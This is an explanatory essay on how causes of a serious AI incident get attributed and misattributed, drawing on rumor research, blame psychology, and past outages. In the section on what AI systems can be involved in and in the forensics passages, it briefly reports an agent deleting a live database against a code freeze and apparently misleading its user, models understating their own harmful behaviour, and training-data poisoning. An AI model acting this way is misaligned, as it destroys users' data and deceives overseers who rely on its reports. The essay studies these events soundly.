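# How the public and officials would explain, and wrongly explain, a serious AI incident as it unfolds

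## What a serious AI incident is and when its cause becomes known

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. Suppose that at 10:40 on a weekday morning a country's card-payment system stops approving transactions. Shops turn customers away, and people online start to speculate about hackers. The company that runs the system finds that an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, changed part of the payment code at 8:00. Nobody knows yet whether the change contributed to the failure, and so whether this is an AI incident, but the finance minister has to speak on television within the hour.

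The minister can honestly offer only a holding statement covering what the government knows, what it does not know, and when it will say more. Most viewers want to know why it happened, and they will settle on an explanation with or without the minister's help, days or weeks before investigators can confirm the cause.

### Definitions

The definition above condenses the one in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates policy. The paper's list of harms covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI incident is serious when it causes deaths, major damage or the loss of an essential service.

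Laws define serious incidents differently, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows by comparing the main definitions. Under the European Union's AI Act, a disruption of infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible" to count, so a payment failure that ends by evening might not qualify. California's law on the most advanced models, whose definition New York has adopted, is broader in one respect because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated.

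Under both the OECD and EU definitions, an event counts only if an AI system led to the harm, directly or indirectly, and nobody can check that at 10:40. The investigation therefore also has to find out whether the minister faces an AI incident at all. The database avoids this problem by accepting allegations, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that later work has added labels for how well established each causal claim is.

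A causal attribution is a judgment about what caused an event, and it can differ from blame, which is a judgment about who is at fault. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read a story in which a user orders an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 62 as a cause and 47 for blame, and the user 82 as a cause and 87 for blame.

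A misattribution is a causal attribution that the evidence later contradicts, or that someone stated with far more confidence than the evidence allowed. An official who announces at 10:45, with no evidence, that the agent broke the payment system has made a misattribution even if the agent did break it. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often such statements prove right. An official who calls ten explanations 70 percent likely, and is right about seven, is well calibrated. Measuring calibration takes a series of statements, so it is hard to do for events as rare as serious AI incidents.

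### Four ways in which AI can be involved

An AI system may act harmfully without anyone telling it to. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, according to the customer's posts, reported by Fortune (2025). The agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

A person may use AI to carry out an attack. In November 2026 the FBI warned of ARTEX, an open-source AI platform that attackers had used to automate parts of their work, according to Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

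A change that AI wrote or prompted people to make may break something. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported that a US senator's office had linked some of the American outages of November 2026 to botched patches for flaws that AI tools had found. In such a case there is no attacker, and the AI has found flaws, as its users wanted.

AI may also be present but irrelevant, which is easy to underrate when an agent changed the code on the morning of the failure. How strongly that change points to AI as the cause depends on the base rate, meaning how often such changes happen anyway. If the agent changes the code every working day, there would have been a change that morning whether or not it did any damage.

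The table runs the payment failure through all four possibilities. The agent changed the code at eight o'clock in every version.

| What happened | Is "AI caused it" true? | What ends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff asked the agent to fix a display error, and it rewrote the approval rules as well | Yes, in the sense most listeners would take | Cutting the agent's access and undoing its change |
| Criminals broke in with the help of an AI tool; the agent's change was harmless | Only in the sense that the attackers' tool was AI | Shutting the attackers out |
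| The agent wrote the patch that staff asked for, and the patch clashed with an older system | Yes, as a faulty repair | Withdrawing the patch |
| A storage unit failed; the agent's change touched something else | No | Replacing the unit |

A minister who said "AI caused it" about the clashing patch would be telling the truth, but many viewers would think that a machine was out of control or that there had been a hostile attack.

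The boundary between misuse and an AI system acting on its own depends on whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the method. Carro and Lagnado varied these choices in a story. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings reversed, with the AI rated 80 as a cause and the user 51. Letting the AI choose the goal too barely changed the ratings further. Participants knew from the first line who had ordered what, but in a real failure somebody has to find that information in a log.

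### The order in which facts arrive

The symptom appears first, and customers may notice it before the operator's monitoring detects it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. The operator then tries to contain the failure by undoing recent changes, switching to a backup or cutting off whatever looks suspicious, and this can work before anyone understands the failure. If payments resume once engineers withdraw the agent's change, that is evidence that the change caused the failure, though the restart that came with the withdrawal may have fixed it instead.

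Engineers then find the proximate fault, the last thing that broke before the symptom appeared, such as a rule that rejects every card. The operator's own logs are often enough for this. Finding the root cause, the underlying fault, means explaining why the agent wrote that rule and why the rule passed testing. This can take weeks, and *Diviner* (2026), a paper on AI agents that diagnose failures in large computing infrastructure, notes that some incidents never get a definitive answer. Regulators and courts assign responsibility last, because they need the earlier findings before they can say who should have acted differently.

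Officials' explanation of a failure can change even when no AI is known to be involved. After a nationwide halt to American flights in November 2026, officials first blamed the replacement of old copper wire, Newsday reported. On 1 December, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration told Congress of a "bad installation" of a router, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). The router was on a fibre-optic line that was itself flawed, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). The European Commission's reporting template also allows for a delay in establishing the cause. The first report, due within days by law, need only give the "likely cause", and the root cause is left to a final report.

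The public may never recognise the causes behind the immediate fault. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 American adults and found that many were aware of failures visible in a system's output, such as invented facts, but that often none were aware of failures that begin with a developer's choices about data, design or release. Their scenarios concerned a fictional chatbot, so applying the finding to a payment system is a guess, though a plausible one.

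### Who holds the facts, and why AI makes them harder to get

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through an invented case. A financial firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and in the end it makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

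- The model's developer holds the training data and the model itself, and traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples.
- The firm holds the logs and the documents that the assistant consulted. It can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reaches a conclusion of medium confidence.
- The regulator sees only what the assistant produced. It can show that the harm is systematic, but not whether the fault lies in the model or in what people fed it, and it then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

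The case illustrates an argument but doesn't test it. Still, the ranking follows from what evidence each party can get, and whoever was hurt first has the least access to the best evidence about root cause. Outside researchers usually have the same access as the regulator. They can question the model if the version involved still exists.

Independent bodies with the power to demand evidence could narrow the gap. The United States has a board to review major cyber incidents, but Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that it has had no members since January 2025, which leaves affected institutions largely to investigate themselves.

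Some of the evidence, such as the text a model was processing when it acted, is usually lost once the request ends unless someone arranged to keep it. Developers that do keep records may not keep them long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Even investigators with full access may not be able to establish the cause. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

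Engineers confirm an ordinary software fault by reproducing it, but this often fails with an AI agent. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that turns chat messages into actions on the user's computer. They fixed every condition they could control and repeated identical requests. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a text file. Its configuration files and folder layout stayed the same from run to run, so investigators have some consistent evidence to work from. But an agent that behaves well in a re-run may still have caused the incident.

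Many products also share one model, so a single fault could look like separate events at a bank, an airline and a hospital on the same morning. Unrelated faults at the three could also be mistaken for one, because all three organisations name the same supplier. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers, cloud providers and the firms that build on a model each see only some of the signs of an AI incident.

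When asked what it had done, the Replit agent wrote that it had panicked and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", but it also appeared to mislead the customer about whether he could recover the data. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict their own behaviour across nine evaluations. A model's answers about itself predicted its conduct no better than its answers about capable AI agents in general, and first-person questions drew answers that understated harmful behaviour. Predicting conduct is a different task from recounting a past act, so the result bears only indirectly on an investigation, but it is reason enough to treat an agent's account as a lead to check against the logs. The reasoning that many models write out before they act is better evidence, and ordinary software produces no equivalent. But Gruber and Hilgert note that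 developers increasingly encrypt this reasoning and release only summaries, which may leave out what influenced the model.

### Two directions of error

Over-attribution to AI means naming AI as the cause when it played no part or a lesser one. Suppose the minister blames the agent for a failure that the storage unit caused. Other firms switch off tools that were working, the agent's developer takes undeserved blame, and engineers search the agent's code for the fault while the unit keeps losing data.

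Under-attribution to AI means blaming a person, an attacker or ordinary software when an AI system was an important cause. For example, the company might dismiss the engineer who approved the change, restore the service and leave the agent's permissions unchanged. The same incident could then happen again the next day, at this company or any other that uses the model, and none of them would have been warned. If officials blame a foreign attacker instead, they risk a dispute with a state that was not involved.

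Leaving the question open does less damage than either. *Diviner* points out that engineers keep looking while a diagnosis is unresolved, but a plausible, unsupported diagnosis diverts them and delays the repair. An open question becomes dangerous when officials wait for proof before they contain anything. They don't need to wait, because containment requires far less evidence than a public verdict. Suppose leaving a faulty agent connected for the afternoon would do fifty times as much harm as suspending a harmless one. Suspension is then the better choice whenever the chance that the agent is at fault exceeds one in 51, or about 2 percent. But announcing on television at those odds that the agent caused the incident would clearly be a misattribution.

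### Reasoning from other events

The gravest AI incidents that people worry about have not happened, so nobody has seen how the public and a government would explain one. The record of smaller incidents is thin. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the vast majority of AI deployments fall outside any reporting framework and that raw incident totals are hard to interpret. The best-known databases draw on news articles, as Ezell and colleagues observe, so they cannot show whether the press got the cause right.

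The remaining evidence is mostly analogy, from blackouts, air crashes, cyberattacks and minor AI failures, along with surveys, experiments and crisis exercises. These sources differ from a serious AI incident in ways that matter. Aircraft wreckage does not change after the crash, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight and holds most of the evidence about it. People answering a survey at home may not respond as they would in a shop where their card has stopped working. Hindsight also affects accounts of past cases. *Diviner* warns that written post-mortems mix what responders knew at the time with what they learned later, so judging whether an early explanation was reasonable means first working out what anyone could have known when it was given.

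## How rumors form and how people assign causes

People whose cards stop working will discuss why long before the company has read its logs. Much of what they pass on will be rumor, meaning unverified explanations or warnings that circulate while people lack confirmed information. Some of it may prove true. Researchers began studying rumor seriously around the Second World War. Their theories differ on how much rumor an event will produce and, more sharply, on whether rumor is a reliable guide to what happened.

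### Importance times ambiguity

In 1947 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed, as a "basic law of rumor", that the amount of rumor in circulation varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence (R ~ i × a).

Because the formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, it predicts no rumor when either is zero. If a crane falls on the payment company's data centre in front of television cameras, there should be almost no rumor about the cause, however many people the failure hurts. If the formula added the two factors instead, it would still predict plenty of rumor about the crane accident. Multiplication also means that reducing ambiguity removes more rumor in more important events. If both factors are scored from 0 to 10, an official statement that cuts ambiguity from 6 to 3 lowers the product from 48 to 24 in an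 event of importance 8, and from 12 to 6 in an event of importance 2. The statement removes four times as much rumor in the more important event, whereas under addition it would remove the same amount in both.

Two decades after Allport and Postman proposed their formula, nobody had demonstrated that exact relationship, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani wrote in his encyclopedia article *Rumor* (1968), though he thought it named the right variables. They had adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions, not from data on rumors. There is better evidence for each factor separately. For importance, Shibutani cites a study of a housing project where residents spread a rumor that a community worker who was trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Of the people with children aged one to five, 62 percent had heard the rumor, compared with 28 percent of the other residents.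 For ambiguity, UC Irvine describes an analysis of Twitter posts during a campus emergency, in which rumors and retweets peaked in a 90-minute gap between official messages. But the gap may also have been the most frightening part of the day, so the timing doesn't show whether ambiguity or fear caused the peak.

Fear may help explain why rumors spread. In *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, DiFonzo and Bordia asked senior communications executives about rumor episodes they had experienced. Important topics produced more rumor activity because they made people anxious, and uncertainty added to anxiety by weakening people's sense of control. These findings rest on executives' recollections of office life, which is quite different from a national emergency. If the pattern holds in an emergency, telling people that their balances are safe and which shops take cash could reduce rumor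 even while the cause is unknown.

*How Idle Is Idle Talk*, a review of a hundred years of rumor research, argues that people who tell rumors often create the ambiguity that is supposed to cause them. Suppose the payment company publishes a log that shows a storage unit failing. Anyone who suspects the AI agent can reply that the agent might have edited the log, which makes the evidence ambiguous again. If so, releasing facts would reduce rumor by less than the formula implies.

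### Distortion or improvised news

Allport and Postman thought of a rumor as a message that degrades as people pass it on. In their experiments, one person described a picture to another, who repeated the description to a third, and so on down a chain. The accounts grew shorter, kept a few striking details, and drifted towards what the tellers already expected. Several other researchers repeated the experiments and got much the same results.

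Shibutani thought that people improvise news together, rather than pass a message down a chain, when they want more information than official channels supply. They pool what they have seen, interpret it using assumptions they already hold, and settle on the version that seems most plausible. The chain experiments left most of this out, since participants had nothing at stake and could not check a claim or learn whom to ignore. Shibutani cites a wartime study in which Theodore Caplow found that many rumors among American soldiers in the South Pacific became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers tried to check what they heard and stopped listening to men who had been wrong before.

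People can search reasonably for an explanation and still reach a false belief. During the invasion of Belgium in the First World War, German soldiers who had expected no resistance met guerrilla tactics from the Belgian army. They interpreted these tactics through stories of French irregular fighters in 1870 and wrongly concluded that Catholic priests were inciting civilians to murder.

Estimates of rumors' accuracy vary widely. The university magazine article *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* reports DiFonzo and Bordia's finding that most workplace rumors were 95 percent accurate. Sandman (2008), a writer on risk communication, cites an accuracy rate of 24 percent for rumors handled by the World Health Organization's Western Pacific office, but doubts that this rate applies everywhere. The workplace figure relies on the memories of employees and public relations staff, who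 may best remember the rumors that came true.

Nicholas DiFonzo, in the encyclopedia article *Rumors* (2008), reports that rumors in established workplace networks tend to be accurate, while those after natural disasters tend to be false. He attributes much of the difference to whether people can check what they hear. Soldiers in one wartime study could ask their officers, and their rumors were highly accurate. Shibutani himself accepted that under intense excitement people stop being critical and believe whatever suits the prevailing mood. So the two sides disagree less about catastrophes than it first appears.

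In an AI incident, the accuracy of rumors should differ from group to group. Engineers at other firms that use the same model can compare a claim with their own logs and know whose word to trust, so their rumors should become more accurate during the day. Customers queuing in a shop can check almost nothing, so their rumors probably won't.

Talk can also calm people who ought to be alarmed. *Collective Communication and Behaviour in Response to Uncertain "Danger" in Network Experiments* describes a simulated emergency in which 2,480 participants in 108 groups exchanged messages and decided whether to "evacuate". People connected in networks were less likely to leave when they needed to than people deciding alone, because false reassurance arose and spread among them. The reverse happened in Port Jervis, New York, in 1955, when a false rumor that a dam was about to break sent residents streaming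 out of town. During an AI incident, rumor could favor either "the machines are out of control" or "it's only another outage", and we can't predict which from rumor theory alone.

### Accurate facts inside a misleading frame

In the spring of 1954, residents of Bellingham, Washington, found small pits in their car windshields and blamed vandals. Within a week, people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were finding pits too, and some suspected fallout from American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) explains that drivers were noticing damage they had overlooked before. The rumor faded when scientists and local authorities, whom people apparently trusted, refuted it.

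The pits were real, and anyone could go outside and find more. An AI incident would offer similar evidence. Once people suspect an agent of breaking the payment system, they will notice the frozen banking app and the faulty ticket machine that they would have ignored the day before. Each fault will look like part of the incident unless somebody knows how often such faults normally happen.

Spiro and Starbird list ten conditions that help a rumor spread, including low trust in official sources, novelty, strong emotion, evidence people can see for themselves, and a chance to take part. An AI incident would score high on most of these. Taking part would be especially easy because anyone with a chatbot could ask it whether it was to blame and post the answer. But Spiro and Starbird offered the list as a tool for setting priorities and had not yet evaluated training based on it. Because the list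 has ten conditions and no weights, it could be used to explain nearly any outcome in hindsight.

Kate Starbird's more recent work concerns collective sensemaking, in which groups fit scraps of evidence into a frame, an interpretation of what the evidence is about. She told the University of Washington (2026) that people are misled by "faulty frames" as well as by bad facts. *What is going on*, by Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron, coded 479 tweets from the 2022 midterm election in Arizona, where some voting machines had malfunctioned. Reports of the malfunction were accurate, but 94 percent of the tweets about election administration framed it in some way, usually as evidence that the election was badly run or rigged. Only about 39 percent stated the frame outright. When an influential account posted evidence without comment, its followers often supplied the accusation. Among the comments,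 17 percent escalated the accusation, for instance from mismanagement to fraud, while 27 percent disputed the frame.

"An AI agent changed the payment code at eight this morning" could work in the same way. The sentence is true and accuses nobody, so a fact-checker has nothing to correct, and readers can add whatever explanation they like. The Arizona tweets, however, come from two days of a bitter election in which accusations of fraud were already common. No similar accusation would be circulating before the payment failure, although people know the story of a machine that escapes its makers' control.

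Precise-sounding rumors may do more harm than wild ones. *Effects of Online Rumors on Attribution of Crisis Responsibility*, from the Institute for Public Relations, summarises an experiment in which 366 participants read about a food-poisoning case whose cause was still uncertain. They believed rumors phrased as fact more than rumors phrased as opinion, and blamed the organisation more as a result. A post naming the file that the agent altered might therefore damage the payment company more than one declaring that AI has gone mad.

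### From cause to blame

Once people have named a cause, they soon look for someone at fault. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes the steps of this search in its path model. A person notices that something has broken a norm, then asks whether an agent (a person or group) caused it. If no agent did, the person may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If one did, the person asks whether the agent meant to. Blame for an intentional act depends on the agent's reasons, so self-defence reduces it and revenge increases it. Blame for an unintentional act depends on obligation (whether the agent should have prevented the harm) and capacity (whether it could have foreseen and stopped it).

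People do not have to deliberate over each step. A school shooting makes cause and intention clear at once, while a scratch on a car door reveals hardly anything, not even whether anyone was involved. A payment failure is at first more like the scratch. But if the first report calls it a "cyberattack", the word implies that someone caused it intentionally, before anyone has looked for evidence.

Applied to an AI agent, the steps become harder to answer.

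| Question in the path model | What is unclear when the suspect is an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Did an agent cause it? | The system acts unprompted and responds to events, which are the cues by which people recognise agents. But blame also requires an agent that can understand norms and adjust its conduct to them, and people disagree about whether AI systems qualify. |
| Was it intentional? | The system may have pursued the step that did the damage without representing the damage as its goal. |
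| What were its reasons? | Its written reasoning looks like a motive, but may not be what produced the act. |
| Should it have prevented the harm? | It has no office or legal duty of its own, so the obligation falls on the developer, the company or a supervisor. |
| Could it have prevented the harm? | Listeners can easily imagine someone limiting its permissions or switching it off. |

If listeners decide that an AI system can't be blamed, the model implies that they will look for whoever had the duty and ability to stop it. Announcing that "the AI did it" may therefore increase the blame on people, especially those in charge, because earlier studies found that a higher position brings stronger obligations. Some listeners will blame the machine anyway, as 36 percent of the American mock jurors did in Nguyen, Xu and colleagues' *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026).

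The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Many studies confirm that people blame intentional harm more than accidental harm. Malle and colleagues admit that direct evidence on obligation is sparse, since most experimenters take it for granted, and the first tests of the whole model came from their own laboratory. In a rival account, the psychologist Mark Alicke reversed the order, arguing that people who dislike someone inflate that person's causal role. In his best-known experiment, participants saw a speeding driver as more of a cause of a crash when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present. If Alicke is right, people who already resent AI companies will see the agent's eight o'clock change as a bigger cause than neutral observers would, given the same evidence. Both processes could operate in the same person.

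### Do people assume intention, and large causes?

*It's no accident* (Rosset, 2008) argues that people judge every action intentional by default and have to override that judgment to see an accident. Participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether the act was deliberate. They chose "deliberate" more often when they had to answer quickly. If this is a general habit, people should be more likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate act during an emergency, when they have to judge quickly.

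Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. Hughes and Sandry (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found no effect of time pressure, and their participants responded faster and more consistently to unintentional acts. Eisenkoeck (2019) reproduced the effect in a doctoral thesis but found little support for the other predictions she tested. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe reported a related finding, that people call a harmful side effect intentional far more often than a helpful one, even when the person responsible cared about neither. A large pre-registered replication found an even stronger effect.

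*Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) offers a way to reconcile some of this. In one of its five studies, 56 students read about a businessman who gave 10 million dollars to a school system for poor children, either freely or because intruders had threatened to kill him. On a scale from 1 to 7, the threat lowered ratings of whether he intentionally "helped the children" from 5.68 to 2.44, but lowered ratings of whether he intentionally performed concrete acts such as writing the cheque only from 6.18 to 4.76. People seem to treat concrete acts as deliberate without much thought, but to consider motives when judging the larger deed.

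That study did not involve an AI system, but it suggests that the wording of an early report matters. "The agent deleted the approval rules" describes a concrete act, which listeners will probably hear as deliberate. "The agent attacked the economy" may lead them to ask what the agent wanted. They may then take a deliberate deletion as evidence of a hostile purpose.

Proportionality bias is the expectation that large effects have large causes. Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques reported in 1979 that people thought a conspiracy more likely when a gunman killed a president than when he missed. They also showed that this can be rational, since a death is some evidence of a conspiracy if conspirators succeed more often than lone gunmen. Later experiments by Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Eric van Dijk (2014) found that larger consequences increased belief in a conspiracy only among participants who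 took the perspective of the people affected. The bias is therefore conditional at best, though in a national failure most of the audience would be among the people affected.

How well the size of an event indicates the size of its cause depends on the system. In a tightly connected network, a small fault can cause a national stoppage, so the scale of a payment failure is weak evidence of the scale of its cause. AI is unusual because it can be either a large cause or a small one. A machine that has escaped human control seems big enough to explain any disaster, while an agent that rewrote too many lines when staff asked it to fix a display error does not. People who expect large events to have large causes may therefore correctly blame AI but still believe the wrong story about what it did. They may just as easily blame a foreign state and overlook the agent's edit.

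### What officials fear and what they gain

Officials judge causes much as everyone else does, but they also control what information is released. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, observe that people who write about panic almost always attribute it to the general public. They propose that elites, or people in positions of power, may fear a panic, cause one, or panic themselves, and they illustrate this with cases including the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The disaster sociologist Kathleen Tierney's description of elite panic, quoted in Wikipedia's *Elite panic*, includes fear of social disorder, an obsession with looting and "actions taken on the basis of rumor". So officials can spread rumors too, and broadcasters will quote them.

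The thesis draws on a long line of disaster research showing that public panic is rare. Studies of the World Trade Center evacuation found that most people left in fairly good order and helped one another. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) opens with a different account, from a construction worker on the 34th floor who described "a mass panic" on the stairs. Officials who believe the standard story that people panic have a reason to hold back bad news. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives, and he later said he had wanted to avoid panic.

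Clarke and Chess fairly call their own argument "evocative, not definitive", since it rests on chosen examples, and officials who promptly tell people a frightening truth are seldom chosen. They also apply the word "panic" to officials more loosely than sociologists apply it to crowds, since officials can withhold information out of cool calculation. And the public can do collective harm without panicking. If people hear that card payments may be down for a week, each has a sensible reason to withdraw cash, and the machines run out. Officials can reasonably worry about that. The evidence supports the narrower claim that officials tend to overestimate how badly people will take bad news.

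Officials also have incentives to reassure the public and to blame a foreign enemy. The Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* argues that leaders know the public will judge them by a crisis they can barely follow. Reassurance carries little risk if payments resume by evening, because few people will remember it, but if they don't resume, the public will be less inclined to believe the next statement. Blaming a foreign enemy is tempting because, under the path model, an intentional culprit draws attention away from those who should have prevented the harm. The minister may still have to explain why the defences were weak, but that is easier than explaining why the government approved the agent.

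Waiting to comment avoids blaming the wrong cause but leaves people with little news. DiFonzo describes an experiment in which participants who read a "no comment" after hearing negative rumors about a food manufacturer were as uncertain and suspicious as those who heard only the rumors. A holding statement lets the minister respond without committing to a cause.

When an AI agent is suspected, a government that has spent the year urging ministries to adopt such agents has a motive to call the failure an ordinary software fault, while one in a dispute with the agent's developer has a motive to blame the agent. Viewers can recognize these motives, and Spiro and Starbird note that rumor is especially valuable when official sources have reasons to hide information.

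### False news online

The best-known measurement of how falsehood spreads online is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They studied stories that six fact-checking organisations had rated, tracing about 126,000 chains of tweets and retweets by some 3 million people from 2006 to 2017. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, and true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Removing automated accounts did not change the conclusion, because bots had spread true and false stories at about the same rate. False stories were also more novel, which fits the older idea that rumors lose their value as they age.

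Fact-checkers choose stories that somebody doubts, so the true stories in the main sample were not typical of news reports, and even less typical of emergency alerts. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral checked a second sample that fact-checkers had not selected and found a similar pattern. In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared true and false sharing chains of equal size and found that the differences in shape largely disappeared. This suggests that false stories spread in much the same way as true ones, but people are a little more ready to pass them on, and that small difference compounds as the stories are shared.

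The study also classifies each story by how it turned out, which nobody can do at 10:45. A confident post that "the AI agent broke the payments" would count as true if the agent later proved responsible, even if its author was guessing. Retweet data classified this way therefore don't measure calibration, so they miss one of the two ways people misattribute an event.

Rumors about an AI incident can spread widely before anyone corrects them. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, reports that viral posts can get half their engagement in under two hours, and that crowd-sourced corrections often arrive after the peak. If the root cause takes weeks to find, no correction could arrive in time. In the first two hours, the only accurate reply may be that nobody knows the cause yet.

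### Asking a chatbot that may be involved

People increasingly check a story by asking a chatbot. On 29 July 2025, phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts after a powerful earthquake off Russia's coast. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled, according to Beaty. Someone who believed Grok and stayed on the beach could have been killed. Meanwhile, AI-generated videos of enormous waves drew millions of views.

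Larger studies have also found errors in AI assistants' answers about current events. The month before, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts involving Grok from the first days of the war between Israel and Iran. Asked about the same AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, Grok alternated between confirming and denying the damage, sometimes within minutes. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported that journalists in 18 countries had found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of about 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news. Those assistants are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But a breaking emergency is still hard for any assistant, because the event is not in its training data and a search in the first hour returns many of the same rumors the user wants to check.

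In an AI incident, the chatbot may run on the model under suspicion. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this model caused the payment failure, and asks the chatbot whether it did. The chatbot probably has no record of what another copy of the model did inside the payment company, so it might deny involvement 90 percent of the time if the model caused the failure and 95 percent of the time if it didn't. With those numbers, a denial lowers the customer's estimate from 20 percent to about 19 percent, so even a correct denial is nearly worthless as evidence.

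An admission by the chatbot would raise the estimate to about 33 percent on the same assumptions, but those assumptions would not hold if the chatbot had picked up the accusation from posts it found online. If the user then posted the "confession" and other chatbots found that post, a single guess would look like several independent sources. Repetition alone can persuade people. DiFonzo describes a Wall Street stockbroker who began to believe a false rumor about the Clinton White House only because he had heard it several times.

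Asking a different company's chatbot about the incident helps if the fault is confined to one model, but not much if both systems search the same posts. The second company may also gain from its rival's trouble. The developer's engineers are best able to answer, but the public has its own reasons to doubt them.

Knowing that convincing fakes exist also makes it easier for people to dismiss real recordings and documents, an effect legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". Shibutani noticed something similar in wartime, when people convinced that the enemy had a powerful propaganda machine could attribute any inconvenient report to it. If many people believe that an AI system is loose in the country's networks and can forge a log file or a minister's voice, they can dismiss both a real log showing that the system wasn't responsible and the minister's announcement that the log is real.

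## Wrong explanations in past accidents, outages and cyberattacks

Past failures give some idea of which wrong explanation people will choose and how long it will last, neither of which we can predict from theory. In each of the seven cases here, an official inquiry or the operator's own engineers eventually worked out most of what had happened, so we can compare the early explanations with the later findings. Officials, journalists and expert engineers all got causes wrong, sometimes for a couple of hours and sometimes for weeks. None of the seven was a serious AI incident in the sense used here, though one began with a file made for a machine-learning model.

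### Officials who disagreed

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the utility spent the first day trying to play down the accident, despite substantial evidence that it was serious. That morning Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, told reporters that everything was under control. By late afternoon he said the situation was more complex than the company had first led the state to believe.

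Later in the week, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, overestimated the danger. On Friday, its staff near Washington calculated that a release of radioactive gas might produce 1,200 millirems an hour on the ground outside the plant, and within seconds they heard that someone had measured exactly 1,200. The reading came from a helicopter directly above the plant's vent stack, where radiation is far higher than on the ground, but the matching numbers helped persuade the staff to recommend an evacuation. Over the weekend, NRC officials feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode. This was a scientific error, because the reactor held too little oxygen for an explosion, and the NRC was then slow to confirm that the bubble could not explode.

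On that Friday the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, which covered a few thousand people. A survey for the NRC later estimated that 144,000 people had left from within 15 miles. When officials contradict one another, acting on the most alarming statement can be sensible rather than a sign of panic. A family with a car and relatives elsewhere lost little by leaving, and might have lost a great deal by staying if that statement had turned out to be right.

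The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found no systematic cover-up. Some official sources were confused about the facts, some people who briefed the press lacked technical expertise, and those who had it often spoke in jargon. To reduce the confusion, those in charge told some potential sources not to give out information. This worked, but it also stopped reporters from checking sources against each other as they normally would. No one learned that about half the core had melted until years later, in the 1980s, after engineers had lowered cameras into the reactor.

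Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with an estimated 50 million people. According to press reports from the time, the Canadian prime minister's office blamed lightning on the American side, Canada's defence minister blamed a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and politicians in New York said the trouble had come from Canada.

The failure had started in Ohio. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reported that the joint inquiry blamed operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power (which supports the voltage on a grid) in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. Power lines had sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed, and its operators did not realise how serious the problem was because their alarm software had failed.

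The accusations may have been honest. Operators know their own part of a grid best, and when a failure cascades, most of them see the disturbance arrive from a neighbour. New York and Ontario could each have correctly reported a surge from across the border. They would have been describing how the failure spread, which listeners easily mistake for where it started.

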